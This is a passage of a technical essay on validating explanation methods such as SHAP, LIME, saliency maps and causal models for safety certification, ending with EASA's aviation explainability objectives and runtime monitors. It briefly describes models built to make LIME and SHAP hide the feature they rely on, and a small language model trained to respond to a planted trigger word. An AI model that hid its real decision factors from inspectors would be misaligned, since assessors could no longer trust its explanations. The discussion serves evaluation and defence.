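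| Interpretable model | Training data | A readable equation, set of curves or list of rules | How does the model calculate any of its outputs? |
| Symbolic agent | Goals, plans and sensor reports | An action, and a record of what led to it | Which stored belief and which plan led to this action? |

### Sharing an output among features

Shapley attribution comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. In machine learning, the features of an input take the place of the members. The method adds features one at a time, notes how much each changes the model's output, and averages over every possible order. The score of feature i is

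φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that does not include i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The sum covers every such set. The factorial term is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a model uses two facts about a car to estimate the probability that the road under it is slippery. Feature A is that the wipers are running, and feature B is that the headlights are on. The model outputs 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

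| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two scores add up to 0.8, which is the difference between the output with both features and the output with neither.

A therefore contributed more than B to the model's output, but this doesn't show what would happen if the driver switched off the wipers. The road would stay just as slippery, because wipers don't make roads wet. The model's output would fall by 0.6 rather than 0.5 if the headlights stayed on, and by 0.8 in a car whose headlights go off with the wipers. To predict any of this, an engineer has to know what causes what outside the model, and Shapley scores don't contain that information.

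An exact calculation for 20 features requires the model's output for more than a million sets of features. SHAP, the best-known version of the method, therefore usually estimates the scores from a sample. LIME, a related method, makes altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. Copies close to the original count most in the fit, and the weights in the sum serve as the explanation.

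### Saliency maps and counterfactuals

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. The map can mislead when the output has levelled off. Suppose an output equals a pixel's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for all higher values. If the pixel's value is 2, the gradient is zero, although that pixel produced the whole output.

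Integrated gradients, a refinement, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance:

score = (x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x at x₀ + α(x − x₀)) dα

In this example the baseline x₀ is 0, and the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance from the baseline, 2, gives the pixel a score of 1. GradCAM, another popular method, measures sensitivity at a late layer of the network and colours broad patches. Guided backpropagation works backwards from the output through the network, discards negative gradients, and gives much sharper pictures.

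A counterfactual is a changed input that would have produced a different decision. In a car that slows down whenever the slippery-road model outputs more than 0.6, removing either the wipers or the headlights from the input would bring the output below the limit. Either removal would change the decision, even though the two inputs have different Shapley scores. Counterfactuals are easier to act on than scores, but there are usually several, and someone has to choose which to report. Like Shapley scores, they describe the model and do not show whether the road itself would be less slippery.

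### Causal models

A structural causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with an equation for each variable. In the wiper example, arrows run from rain to the wipers and from rain to the slippery road. To model someone switching the wipers off by hand, an engineer deletes the arrow from rain to the wipers and recalculates. The road stays slippery because no arrow runs from the wipers to the road.

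The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(wipers = off), to distinguish it from observing cars whose wipers happen to be off, most of which are on dry roads. He separates questions into three levels, from lowest to highest: what tends to occur together, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened in a particular case. Researchers cannot answer the higher-level questions from data about what occurs together unless they make further assumptions or run an experiment.

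Engineers can draw the arrows in a causal diagram from what they already know, or software can infer some of them by testing which variables remain related when others are held constant. The software can miss weak effects or point an arrow the wrong way.

### Systems that record their own reasons

Some interpretable models are short equations rather than sets of curves like those in the pneumonia model. Vinuesa and colleagues describe sparse regression, in which software starts with a library of possible terms and keeps as few as it can while still fitting the data. Software fitting data from braking tests might start with speed, speed squared, speed cubed and air temperature, and keep only speed squared. An engineer could then check the equation against the physics of braking.

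Symbolic agents choose actions using logical rules. Luckcuck and colleagues designed a nuclear inspection robot whose agent stores beliefs (statements about itself and its surroundings), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is pursuing now). The component containing this agent passes on all sensor information and records which event triggered each plan. To explain why the robot skipped a stop, the software looks up the event that changed the plan and the belief that followed from it.

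Engineers can also use a program to check every decision such an agent could make. Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of proving that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination, although a faulty sensor could make that belief wrong. Their architecture was a design they had not yet implemented. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies of systems that explain themselves. They found that most of the approaches were also conceptual and that there was no agreed standard for evaluating the explanations.

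### What safety standards ask of an explanation

SHAP is the most common method in research on explaining automated driving, according to a survey of 84 papers, but Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) argue in *Output Type Before Quality* that engineers should choose a method by the kind of evidence they need. They drew 19 criteria from four safety publications: the AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, ISO 26262, ISO 21448, and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles. The criteria cover seven stages of a system's life, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. One requires a directed causal path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour, because ISO/PAS 8800 describes how a triggering condition leads to an error that spreads through the system.

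The researchers compared six classes of method. A method scores 2 on a criterion if its type of output can satisfy that criterion, 1 if it can do so only partly, and 0 if it cannot. SHAP scores 0 for the causal path because its output is a ranked list, which has no arrows. A structural causal model has arrows by definition, so it scores 2 even if they show the wrong causes.

| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
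|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasons written by the driving model itself | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For each stage, they subtracted the best score among the four non-causal methods from the best score among the two causal ones and divided by the highest possible score. They call causal methods necessary where this gap is at least 30 per cent. Hazard identification has four criteria and a maximum score of 8. The structural causal model scored 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of 62 per cent. The gap was 50 per cent for both incident investigation and data management. At the other four stages, causal methods did no better than non-causal ones. Changing any single score by one step leaves all three gaps above 30 per cent.

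The result depends more on how the researchers read the standards. Where a standard asks for causes, they take it to mean Pearl's interventions, not just a well-reasoned account. Where it asks engineers to identify insufficiencies in the data, they include finding which triggering conditions are underrepresented. They acknowledge that other readings would produce criteria more neutral between methods. The four researchers all work for NVIDIA and did the scoring themselves, although they say the criteria do not depend on any of its products. The scores are a useful guide to which outputs have the right form, but a certifier who reads "cause" more loosely need not accept that causal methods are necessary.

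The researchers tried three of the six classes of method on an NVIDIA driving model, using 1,996 clips of real driving from an NVIDIA dataset. They disturbed the clips in seven ways and measured how far the planned path moved. The fitted causal model linked the path to added brightness, darkness and random noise, but not to fog, rain, motion blur or a blocked sensor. With a looser statistical threshold, it also linked the path to fog. A plain comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips showed that all seven disturbances affected the path.

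SHAP placed the true disturbance among its top five features in 52.9 per cent of the failures the researchers tested it on. In one case, added brightness moved the planned path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal, and SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The causal model also pointed to a symptom instead of the cause. When the researchers tried to identify the disturbance from its later effects alone, they were right 30.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had always guessed the most common disturbance.

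Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that a method with the right type of output can still give a wrong answer, and that checking the content remains an unsolved problem. They describe the plain comparison as correlational, which seems too modest. They added the disturbances themselves, so the comparison was an experiment and answered a causal question without a fitted causal model. An experiment may be the better evidence when engineers can change the suspected cause and run the system again, while a causal model has more to offer when they can't.

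### Randomising the model

Researchers usually don't know the true explanation for a large neural network's output, so they test explanation methods indirectly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) described one of the earliest influential tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This removes what the network has learned, so a map that explains its classifications should change.

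The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the network was randomized, but those from guided backpropagation barely did, even when the whole network was random. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative scores soon bore no relation to the original ones, but the outline of the bird stayed visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input image. Some maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

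In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The network could not classify new pictures better than chance, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and someone looking at the map could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

Later work made these results less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested guided backpropagation on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The method highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The outcome of a randomisation test therefore depends partly on the pictures. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to object detectors, which include the networks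 that find pedestrians.

Failing such a test is a good reason to doubt a method for that task, but passing is only weak evidence that the method works. A program that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass, because changing the weights would change the pattern.

### Deleting features

If a detector relied on a person's head, covering the head should lower its score for "pedestrian". Tests of this kind use two common measures:

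- comprehensiveness = score for the full input − score without the features named in the explanation
- sufficiency = score for the full input − score with only those features

A faithful explanation should have a high value for comprehensiveness and a low value for sufficiency, but the two measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose a detector's score is 0.9 for a whole person, 0.6 for the head alone and 0.1 for the legs alone. The score is 0.8 with the head covered and 0.6 with the legs covered. An explanation that identifies the legs does better on comprehensiveness, because covering the legs lowers the score by 0.3 and covering the head lowers it by only 0.1. An explanation that identifies the head does better on sufficiency, because keeping only the head lowers the score by 0.3, while keeping only the legs lowers it by 0.8.

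A third measure, infidelity, applies to scores such as Shapley values. It uses the scores to predict how much the output will fall when certain features are removed, and averages the squared errors. In the slippery-road example, it can compare the Shapley scores of 0.5 and 0.3 with alternative scores of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Removed from the input | Actual fall | Shapley prediction | Rival prediction |
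|---|---|---|---|
| Wipers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Headlights | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The rival has no error if testers remove only one feature at a time. If they give all three removals equal weight, its average squared error is 0.013, compared with 0.007 for the Shapley scores.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that such conflicts can arise without faulty measurement, because the requirement that an explanation reflect the model's behaviour does not specify which changes to the input matter, what counts as a match, or how to combine the results. Testers have to justify these choices by the purpose of the explanation.

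Another test checks whether the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some methods pass automatically because they are designed to produce scores with this total. In the slippery-road example, scores of 0.8 for the wipers and 0 for the headlights also add up correctly, although the headlights affected the output.

Deletion also creates unnatural inputs. A detector that has never processed a person with a grey square covering the head may respond to the square. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes this as a basic weakness of such tests, and reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map, beat leading methods on existing measures. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which the scores must predict the effects of changes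 within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained to handle changes of that kind. For a pedestrian detector, this would mean training it on images of partly covered people before testing it on them.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows that a network may produce the same output for an altered picture by using different internal features. An explanation can therefore pass a test that compares only outputs, even if it doesn't identify what led to the original decision.

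### Planting a known cause

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building a model whose workings they already know. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote small networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and compared the scores from common explanation methods with the expected ones. One network adds up weighted features. In another, some features cancel the effect of others, just as a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has taken a fever drug. The table gives the average squared error for three harder cases.

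| Method | Features that cancel others | Features that change others' weights | Output needs every condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME (plain linear version) | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

All five methods had an error of zero, to three decimal places, on the network that adds up features, but no method did best in every other case. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them probably comes mostly from how they approximate. An engineer who writes only "we used Shapley values" in a safety case therefore omits an important detail, which is how the values were approximated. Lee and colleagues derived the expected answers by setting features to a baseline value,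 usually zero, so those answers also reflect a choice of baseline.

The benchmark also exposed a fault in explanation software. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, should have ignored some irrelevant features but had an average error of 62.9 on them. This happened because Captum, a popular software library, applied a step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. Because the fault was in the code, a review of the method's mathematics would have missed it.

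Lee and colleagues also trained networks on pictures of objects against textured backgrounds. When each object appeared equally often with each background, three methods placed 94 to 96 per cent of the attribution on the object for a convolutional network, a common type of image model. When certain objects usually came with certain backgrounds, this fell to about 50 per cent, which is consistent with the network having learned to use the background. For a vision transformer trained on the balanced pictures, the figure was only 68 to 71 per cent. Either the explanations were wrong or the transformer relied more on the background. The experiment can't determine which, because the transformer was trained rather than written by hand, so how much it used the background isn't known independently.

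In a test with text, researchers trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. They scored each explanation method by the share of its attribution that fell on the trigger. For the more reliable of two versions, deleting each word in turn scored a perfect 1.0, Shapley value sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04. For the other version, every method scored below 0.1. Anyone who plants a cause therefore needs to check that the model uses it, since otherwise a good method will appear to fail.

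Handwritten networks are much simpler than the ones in cars. Most in this benchmark had ten inputs, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that success on them does not guarantee success on real models. Failure is more informative, because if a method can't find a known cause among ten features, there is little reason to trust it to find an unknown one among thousands of pixels.

### Comparing methods with each other

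If two explanation methods disagree about the same output, at least one may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things. Methods that agree can also both be wrong, because they can share a flaw. For example, guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with GradCAM both failed the original randomisation tests.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) describes LATEC, a comparison of 17 saliency methods on 20 measures, with 326,790 maps and 378,000 scores. This many scores help show which rankings hold when the model, data or measure changes, but the scores are only as good as the measures. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) reports that when researchers tested ten measures, none performed perfectly, and concludes that the measures may not yet be reliable enough for real use.

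Testing an explanation method against the results of interventions is more informative than checking how many methods agree. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP this way on 116 internal features of a language model. The researchers altered the features and checked whether the SHAP scores had predicted the effects. The scores' correlation with how much each feature mattered was 0.26 in one version of the test and 0.28 in another, where 1 would be perfect. SHAP did not reliably predict whether a feature would push the output up or down. In the first version, the weights of a simple linear model predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. The results might be different for a pedestrian detector, but they show that an established method can be poor at predicting what happens when someone changes the features it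 has scored.

### When the developer wants to hide something

All these tests depend on the developer not trying to mislead anyone. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a developer can build a model whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide the feature it relies on, even if that feature is a person's race. A method that works on honestly built models may therefore fail on one designed to pass inspection. This was an early attack on particular versions of two methods, so it doesn't show that every explanation is easy to fake.

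*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), a white paper from Germany's information security agency, BSI, questions whether assessors can use post hoc explanations securely and reliably, but considers them useful for research and for improving models. The distinction is reasonable because an engineer debugging her own model has no motive to deceive herself, while a company seeking approval might have a motive to deceive assessors.

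### What would validate an explanation method

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue that certifiers should set limits for explanations as well as for predictions. Their main theorem compares two models that differ only in how they treat one input, which is always zero in the test data. For example, the input could be a warning signal from a sensor. One model ignores the signal, while the other stops reporting pedestrians when the signal comes on. Both models give identical predictions on the test data, so no measure of accuracy or confidence on those data can distinguish them. Reading the second model's weights would reveal the difference.

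The theorem is correct about tests on a fixed sample, but it does not show that explanations are the only remedy. A tester who thinks of the warning signal can switch it on and observe the model's response without looking inside the model. An explanation can also miss the fault. If the model reacts only when the signal exceeds 0.5, the gradient is zero when the signal is zero, so a gradient map computed there would show no dependence on the signal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a related point about safety, that an explanation of average behaviour may omit an internal pathway that is active only on unusual inputs.

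Validation would have to start with a stated use for the explanations. Shanklin and colleagues use the example of American lenders, who must send a notice giving the principal reasons when they refuse credit. That requirement supports some choices about how to test the explanations and leaves others open. For a pedestrian detector, the claim might be that the method can reveal when the detector relies on the stripes of a crossing. The developer and the certifier would agree in advance on the changes to make, the measure to use and the result that counts as a pass, so nobody could pick a favourable measure afterwards.

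The most direct evidence would come from planted faults. Engineers would train versions of the actual detector to rely on stripes, parked vans or other misleading cues, confirm that each version does so, and mix them with sound versions. An assessor who does not know which is which would then try to identify the faulty ones from the explanations. By the formula used for miles without a crash, she would have to find about 30 planted faults without missing any to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the method reveals at least 90 per cent of such faults. To show 99 per cent, she would need about 300.

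The rate of false alarms also matters. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 releases have such a fault, and the method flags 90 per cent of the faulty releases and 10 per cent of the sound ones. It would flag 18 faulty releases and 98 sound ones, so only about 16 per cent of flags would be correct. A flag would therefore justify a further test, but not rejecting the release. If the method raised no flag, the chance of a fault would fall from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. With measured rates like these, a certifier could treat an explanation as evidence of known strength, provided the planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. This is difficult to establish because engineers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

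The assessor should also test the explanations in real conditions. If they indicate that the detector relies on stripes, she can take it to crossings where the stripes have worn away and see whether it misses people there. She should include rare conditions, such as night-time or snow, if the operational design domain covers them. Shakhovska and colleagues found that predictions got worse when conditions drifted from the training data, while explanations got worse when training data were scarce or engineers had compressed the model to run on smaller hardware.

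Developers commonly compress models that have to run on a car's own computer, so an explanation method validated on the laboratory version may not work on the version in the car. The assessor would need to test the compressed version and repeat at least some of the tests after each update.

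## What aviation regulators ask of explanations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes aviation safety rules for the EU and certifies aircraft. In March 2024 it published a 283-page concept paper on machine learning, which includes 19 numbered objectives for explanations, EXP-01 to EXP-19. They set out what an applicant (a company seeking approval) should be able to show. For many of them, EASA also describes the evidence it expects to accept.

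The concept paper is guidance and is not binding by itself. EASA can make its contents binding on a particular project through special conditions, which set requirements for matters the existing rules don't cover. EASA reports that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way.

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, at the right time and in the right detail. An explanation therefore has to be both true and suited to its audience. A graph of a network's inner workings might help an engineer find a fault but would be no use to a pilot about to land.

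### Why learning assurance comes first

EASA uses learning assurance to replace the part of conventional software assurance that does not work for machine learning. It covers the planned steps an applicant takes to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the trained model meets its requirements and works on unseen data. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on EASA's latest draft, describes the process as two Vs side by side, forming a W. One V covers the data that shape the model, and the other covers building the model into working hardware and software.

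Suppose a company trains a neural network to find the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera. It has to state the conditions in which the network will work, collect pictures that represent them, check the labels, and keep the pictures for training apart from those for the final test. It then has to show how far the test result will carry over to new pictures. For n independent test pictures drawn from the same conditions as the real ones, a standard bound states that, with 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate differs from the measured one by at most

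√(ln(40) / (2n))

With 10,000 pictures the bound is about 1.4 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million pictures. The bound also fails if real conditions differ from those in the test, so its validity depends heavily on how well the company has described those conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which includes work from the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA relies on such descriptions without telling developers how to write them, and proposes a standard table format for writing them.

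EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, because explanations are impractical without confidence in a model's performance and intended behaviour. If the runway network has learned from badly labelled pictures, it should not be in the aircraft, even if the pilot gets an accurate explanation of its reasoning. Some explanation methods also produce a plausible picture for a network that has learned nothing, as the tests with random weights showed.

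During development, however, learning assurance and explanation depend on each other. The pneumonia model passed its tests on hospital records, and the researchers discovered the problem with those records by reading the model. EASA expects explanation methods to support learning assurance, and admits that learning assurance may leave the inside of a complex network obscure. Engineers would train a model, check explanations for signs of trouble, correct the data and train again.

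EASA doesn't yet accept machine learning in aviation's most critical systems, so neither kind of evidence has to support the one-in-a-billion claims that aviation makes for them. Aviation grades the parts of an aircraft system downwards from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. For supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, EASA will at first accept only components without level A or B parts. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. Its reasons are limited experience and missing means of compliance. For now, the objectives on explanation therefore apply only to less critical parts.

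### Explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators

EXP-01 to EXP-09 concern people who need to understand the system before it enters service or after something has happened. EASA expects these people to want much more technical detail than a pilot would.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise |
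| EXP-02 | Describe what each of them needs |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Make the system indicate how confident it is in its output |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within stated limits |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring |
| EXP-09 | Record the data that people will need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |

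Under EXP-02, explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. The last aim is the most ambitious. An explanation can reveal that the runway network relies on the approach lights, but 500 explanations that show nothing odd are weak evidence that the network has no fault, unless tests with planted faults have shown how often the method finds them.

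EASA lists possible methods under EXP-03. Those for explaining the whole model include searching for the inputs that most strongly activate a part of the network, and those for explaining a single output include saliency maps and local approximations such as LIME's. EASA describes the list as illustrative and suited mainly to image networks, and expects research to improve on it. The objective is for methods "satisfying" the stated needs, so an authority could demand proof that they do, but it includes no measure of accuracy. An applicant could propose guided backpropagation despite its poor results in those tests with random weights, and a poorly informed assessor might accept it.

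Another weakness appears when a company reuses an approved model on a different hardware platform. EASA expects no change under EXP-03, so the company can take credit for its earlier work on explanation methods, even though the move can include changes to the hardware and software architecture. Given Shakhovska and colleagues' results on compressed models, this credit seems too generous unless the company checks the methods again. EASA does require the company to reassess confidence, monitoring and recording.

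EXP-09 requires recording to start by the time the system begins to operate and continue until it stops. The airline uses the recordings to monitor whether its crews use the system safely, and the manufacturer uses them to look for signs that real inputs are drifting away from those it assumed. Accident investigators also need them. The recordings do not explain a decision by themselves, but nobody could reconstruct what the model received and what it did next without them.

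### What a pilot or controller should be told

EXP-10 to EXP-17 cover explanations for people using the system while it is operating, and EXP-18 and EXP-19 add training and warnings. One of EASA's examples is a cognitive assistant that recommends where to divert a flight. The pilot has to make the choice, perhaps with a sick passenger on board and worsening weather.

The central requirement is relevance. Under EXP-12, explanations should help the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests six things an explanation might contain, shown here with invented examples in which the assistant recommends an airport other than the nearest.

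| Possible content | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Reach a hospital as soon as possible |
| Background to the training | The training data contained few winter landings at small airports |
| Usual way of reasoning | Crosswind counted most heavily against the nearest airport |
| Context considered | Fuel, runway length and current weather |
| Trade-offs | Twelve more minutes in the air in exchange for a longer runway |
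| Sources | A weather report issued ten minutes ago |

The source of the data may be the most useful line here, because a newer weather report would give the pilot a specific reason to overrule the assistant. The line on training data helps her judge when to be careful, but not whether this recommendation is wrong.

She won't have time for all six. A 60-word explanation takes about 18 seconds to read at 200 words a minute, and an aircraft on approach at 70 metres per second covers nearly 1.3 kilometres in that time. Under EXP-13, applicants should therefore match the detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system. Users should also be able to set the level of detail where the system allows customisation (EXP-14) and to ask for more (EXP-16).

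Adjusting an explanation's detail to the user's trust could be unsafe. EASA observes that someone who trusts a system might accept a shorter explanation, while someone who doubts it might ask for a longer one. But a pilot who trusts the assistant too much is the one who most needs to know that its weather report is old. It would be safer to decide which facts could change a pilot's decision and always show those.

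In EXP-15, EASA asks applicants to consider how urgent the situation is and how the action will affect the operation when they decide the timing of an explanation. If a system can lower the undercarriage by itself, for example, EASA wants it to inform the crew beforehand, because lowering the wheels changes how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when the situation is very urgent, and allows the explanation to come afterwards. Training also provides what EASA calls latent explainability, meaning that a pilot who has learned how a system usually works can often interpret its behaviour without a message on a screen.

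In EXP-17, EASA asks the applicant to "ensure the validity" of the explanation for each relevant output. It devotes one sentence to this and suggests no means of compliance, although it does for relevance, detail and timing. Validity is the hardest of these to ensure. An explanation can be clear, short and on time, and still name a factor that had no effect on the decision.

Part of the gap would be easy to fill for the diversion assistant. If the screen gives crosswind as the main reason for rejecting the nearest airport, engineers can repeat the case in a simulator with calm air there. If the assistant still rejects the airport, the explanation has misled the pilot or left out something important. Engineers could measure how often the stated reason passes this check over many simulated flights. The check is harder when several factors are each enough to rule out an airport, because removing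 only one doesn't change the decision. Engineers would also need to try removing those factors together.

### How the need changes with the system's authority

EASA sorts AI systems into levels according to what the system does and how much authority the user keeps. The need for explanations during operation varies with the level.

| Level | Example | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: adds to what a person perceives | A better display of nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing rules on cockpit design |
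| 1B: helps a person choose | A recommended diversion | Enough to make the decision |
| 2A: carries out assigned tasks under a person's oversight | Setting up the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate |
| 2B: shares a goal with a person and adjusts the division of work | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and agree on a plan |
| 3A: acts by itself, and a person can override it when needed | One person on the ground in charge of several drones | Enough to decide whether to override |
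| 3B: acts with no end user | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no user |

The need is therefore small at level 1A, where the system changes little about the pilot's work, larger where people and machines share the decisions, and absent at 3B. The development needs remain at every level, and EASA expects the guidance on them to depend mainly on how critical the system is.

Level 3A may be the hardest to design for. The person on the ground isn't following each drone, so she needs an explanation of what the drone was doing and why it now needs her attention. Suppose she is responsible for ten drones, each of which raises an alert once every two hours on average, and each alert takes her three minutes. If the alerts are independent, there is a one-in-five chance that another drone will raise one while she is dealing with the first. Shorter explanations reduce that chance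 but give her less information. If bad weather reaches all ten drones at once, the alerts will not be independent and she may have no time for any explanation.

At 3B, nobody can notice a bad reason during operation and step in, so the people who approve the system have to find such reasons beforehand, from explanations of the whole model or from other evidence. Other people affected by the system, including air traffic controllers who have to fit the aircraft into surrounding traffic, may still need to know its planned actions, which are easier to provide than the reasons for them.

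### From guidance to rules

In November 2025, EASA began turning its guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, link this work to articles of the Act, including those on transparency and human oversight. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers data-driven systems and aims for AI that is "technically reliable and operationally understandable".

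In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, where the user may be remote or absent.

| Document | Scope | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Machine learning, Levels 1 and 2 | Published guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | General standards for data-driven systems that assist or work with people | Comments closed in March; EASA's responses still to come |
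| Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Comments closed in August |

AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that a second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Applicants can't treat the proposed wording as settled until EASA has answered the comments and adopted final specifications.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* covers the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03 and reports that EASA keeps the two kinds of explainability, one for users and one for engineers, certifiers and investigators. For Level 3, the proposal introduces remote oversight, in which a person steps in when alerted, and delegated oversight, in which an independent system does the monitoring. Under delegated oversight, an explanation could give the supervising program the measured crosswind, the confidence and the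 limits that the other system must stay within, rather than a sentence about crosswind. People would then need explanations mainly to check that the supervising program works properly.

The draft would also let EASA lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set floor. Issue 02 allows no reduction for parts of a learned component. The change is sensible where a warning system might prevent many accidents and cause few, but the applicant would first have to show the benefit, and would again face the problem of measuring rare events.

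The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes frozen models from those that continue to learn. This distinction does not determine a system's EASA level, because a frozen model can either advise a pilot or fly the aircraft without one.

The United States and Europe also work on common industry standards. When EASA issued its 2024 paper, SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, were still jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EASA planned to draw on this work to complete its means of compliance. A shared standard would spare manufacturers from preparing two sets of evidence, but it would help with EXP-17 only if it included a test of whether explanations are true.

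### Checks that run during the flight

Three of EASA's explainability objectives describe runtime monitors, which are separate checks for unsafe or unfamiliar conditions during operation. Each monitor checks different things, so one may catch a fault that another misses.

Under EXP-05, the system monitors its inputs. A simple check tests whether each value lies within the range the designers allowed. EASA also wants a check on the distribution of values, because each can be acceptable while the combination is not. An air temperature of 35 degrees and snow on the runway may each be within limits, but if sensors report both, something has probably gone wrong.

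EXP-06 concerns the outputs. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second gets 7 metres closer to the runway every tenth of a second. If the network's distance estimate drops by 200 metres between two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart, at least one of the estimates is wrong, and the monitor can reject the result without information about how the network works.

Under EXP-04 and EXP-07, the system calculates its confidence and checks that it is high enough. This figure is only useful if the network is calibrated, meaning that about 990 of every 1,000 answers given with 99 per cent confidence are right. A network can be well calibrated overall but overconfident in rare conditions. If it is right in 985 of 990 ordinary cases and 5 of 10 cases in fog, it still gets 990 right in total, but half its answers in fog are wrong.

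The monitor's warning must lead to a response. Under EXP-18, users should have training and procedures that tell them how to respond, and under EXP-19, they should receive information about unsafe conditions early enough to act. When there is no time for a person to respond, engineers can design the monitor to switch control to a simpler program. That program may be slower or less efficient, but it is small enough to verify by conventional methods.

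Suppose a learned system steers an aircraft along a taxiway, a use that EASA has studied with Boeing. The simple controller can do one thing, which is to brake in a straight line. At speed v, with a delay t before braking starts and a deceleration a, the aircraft needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

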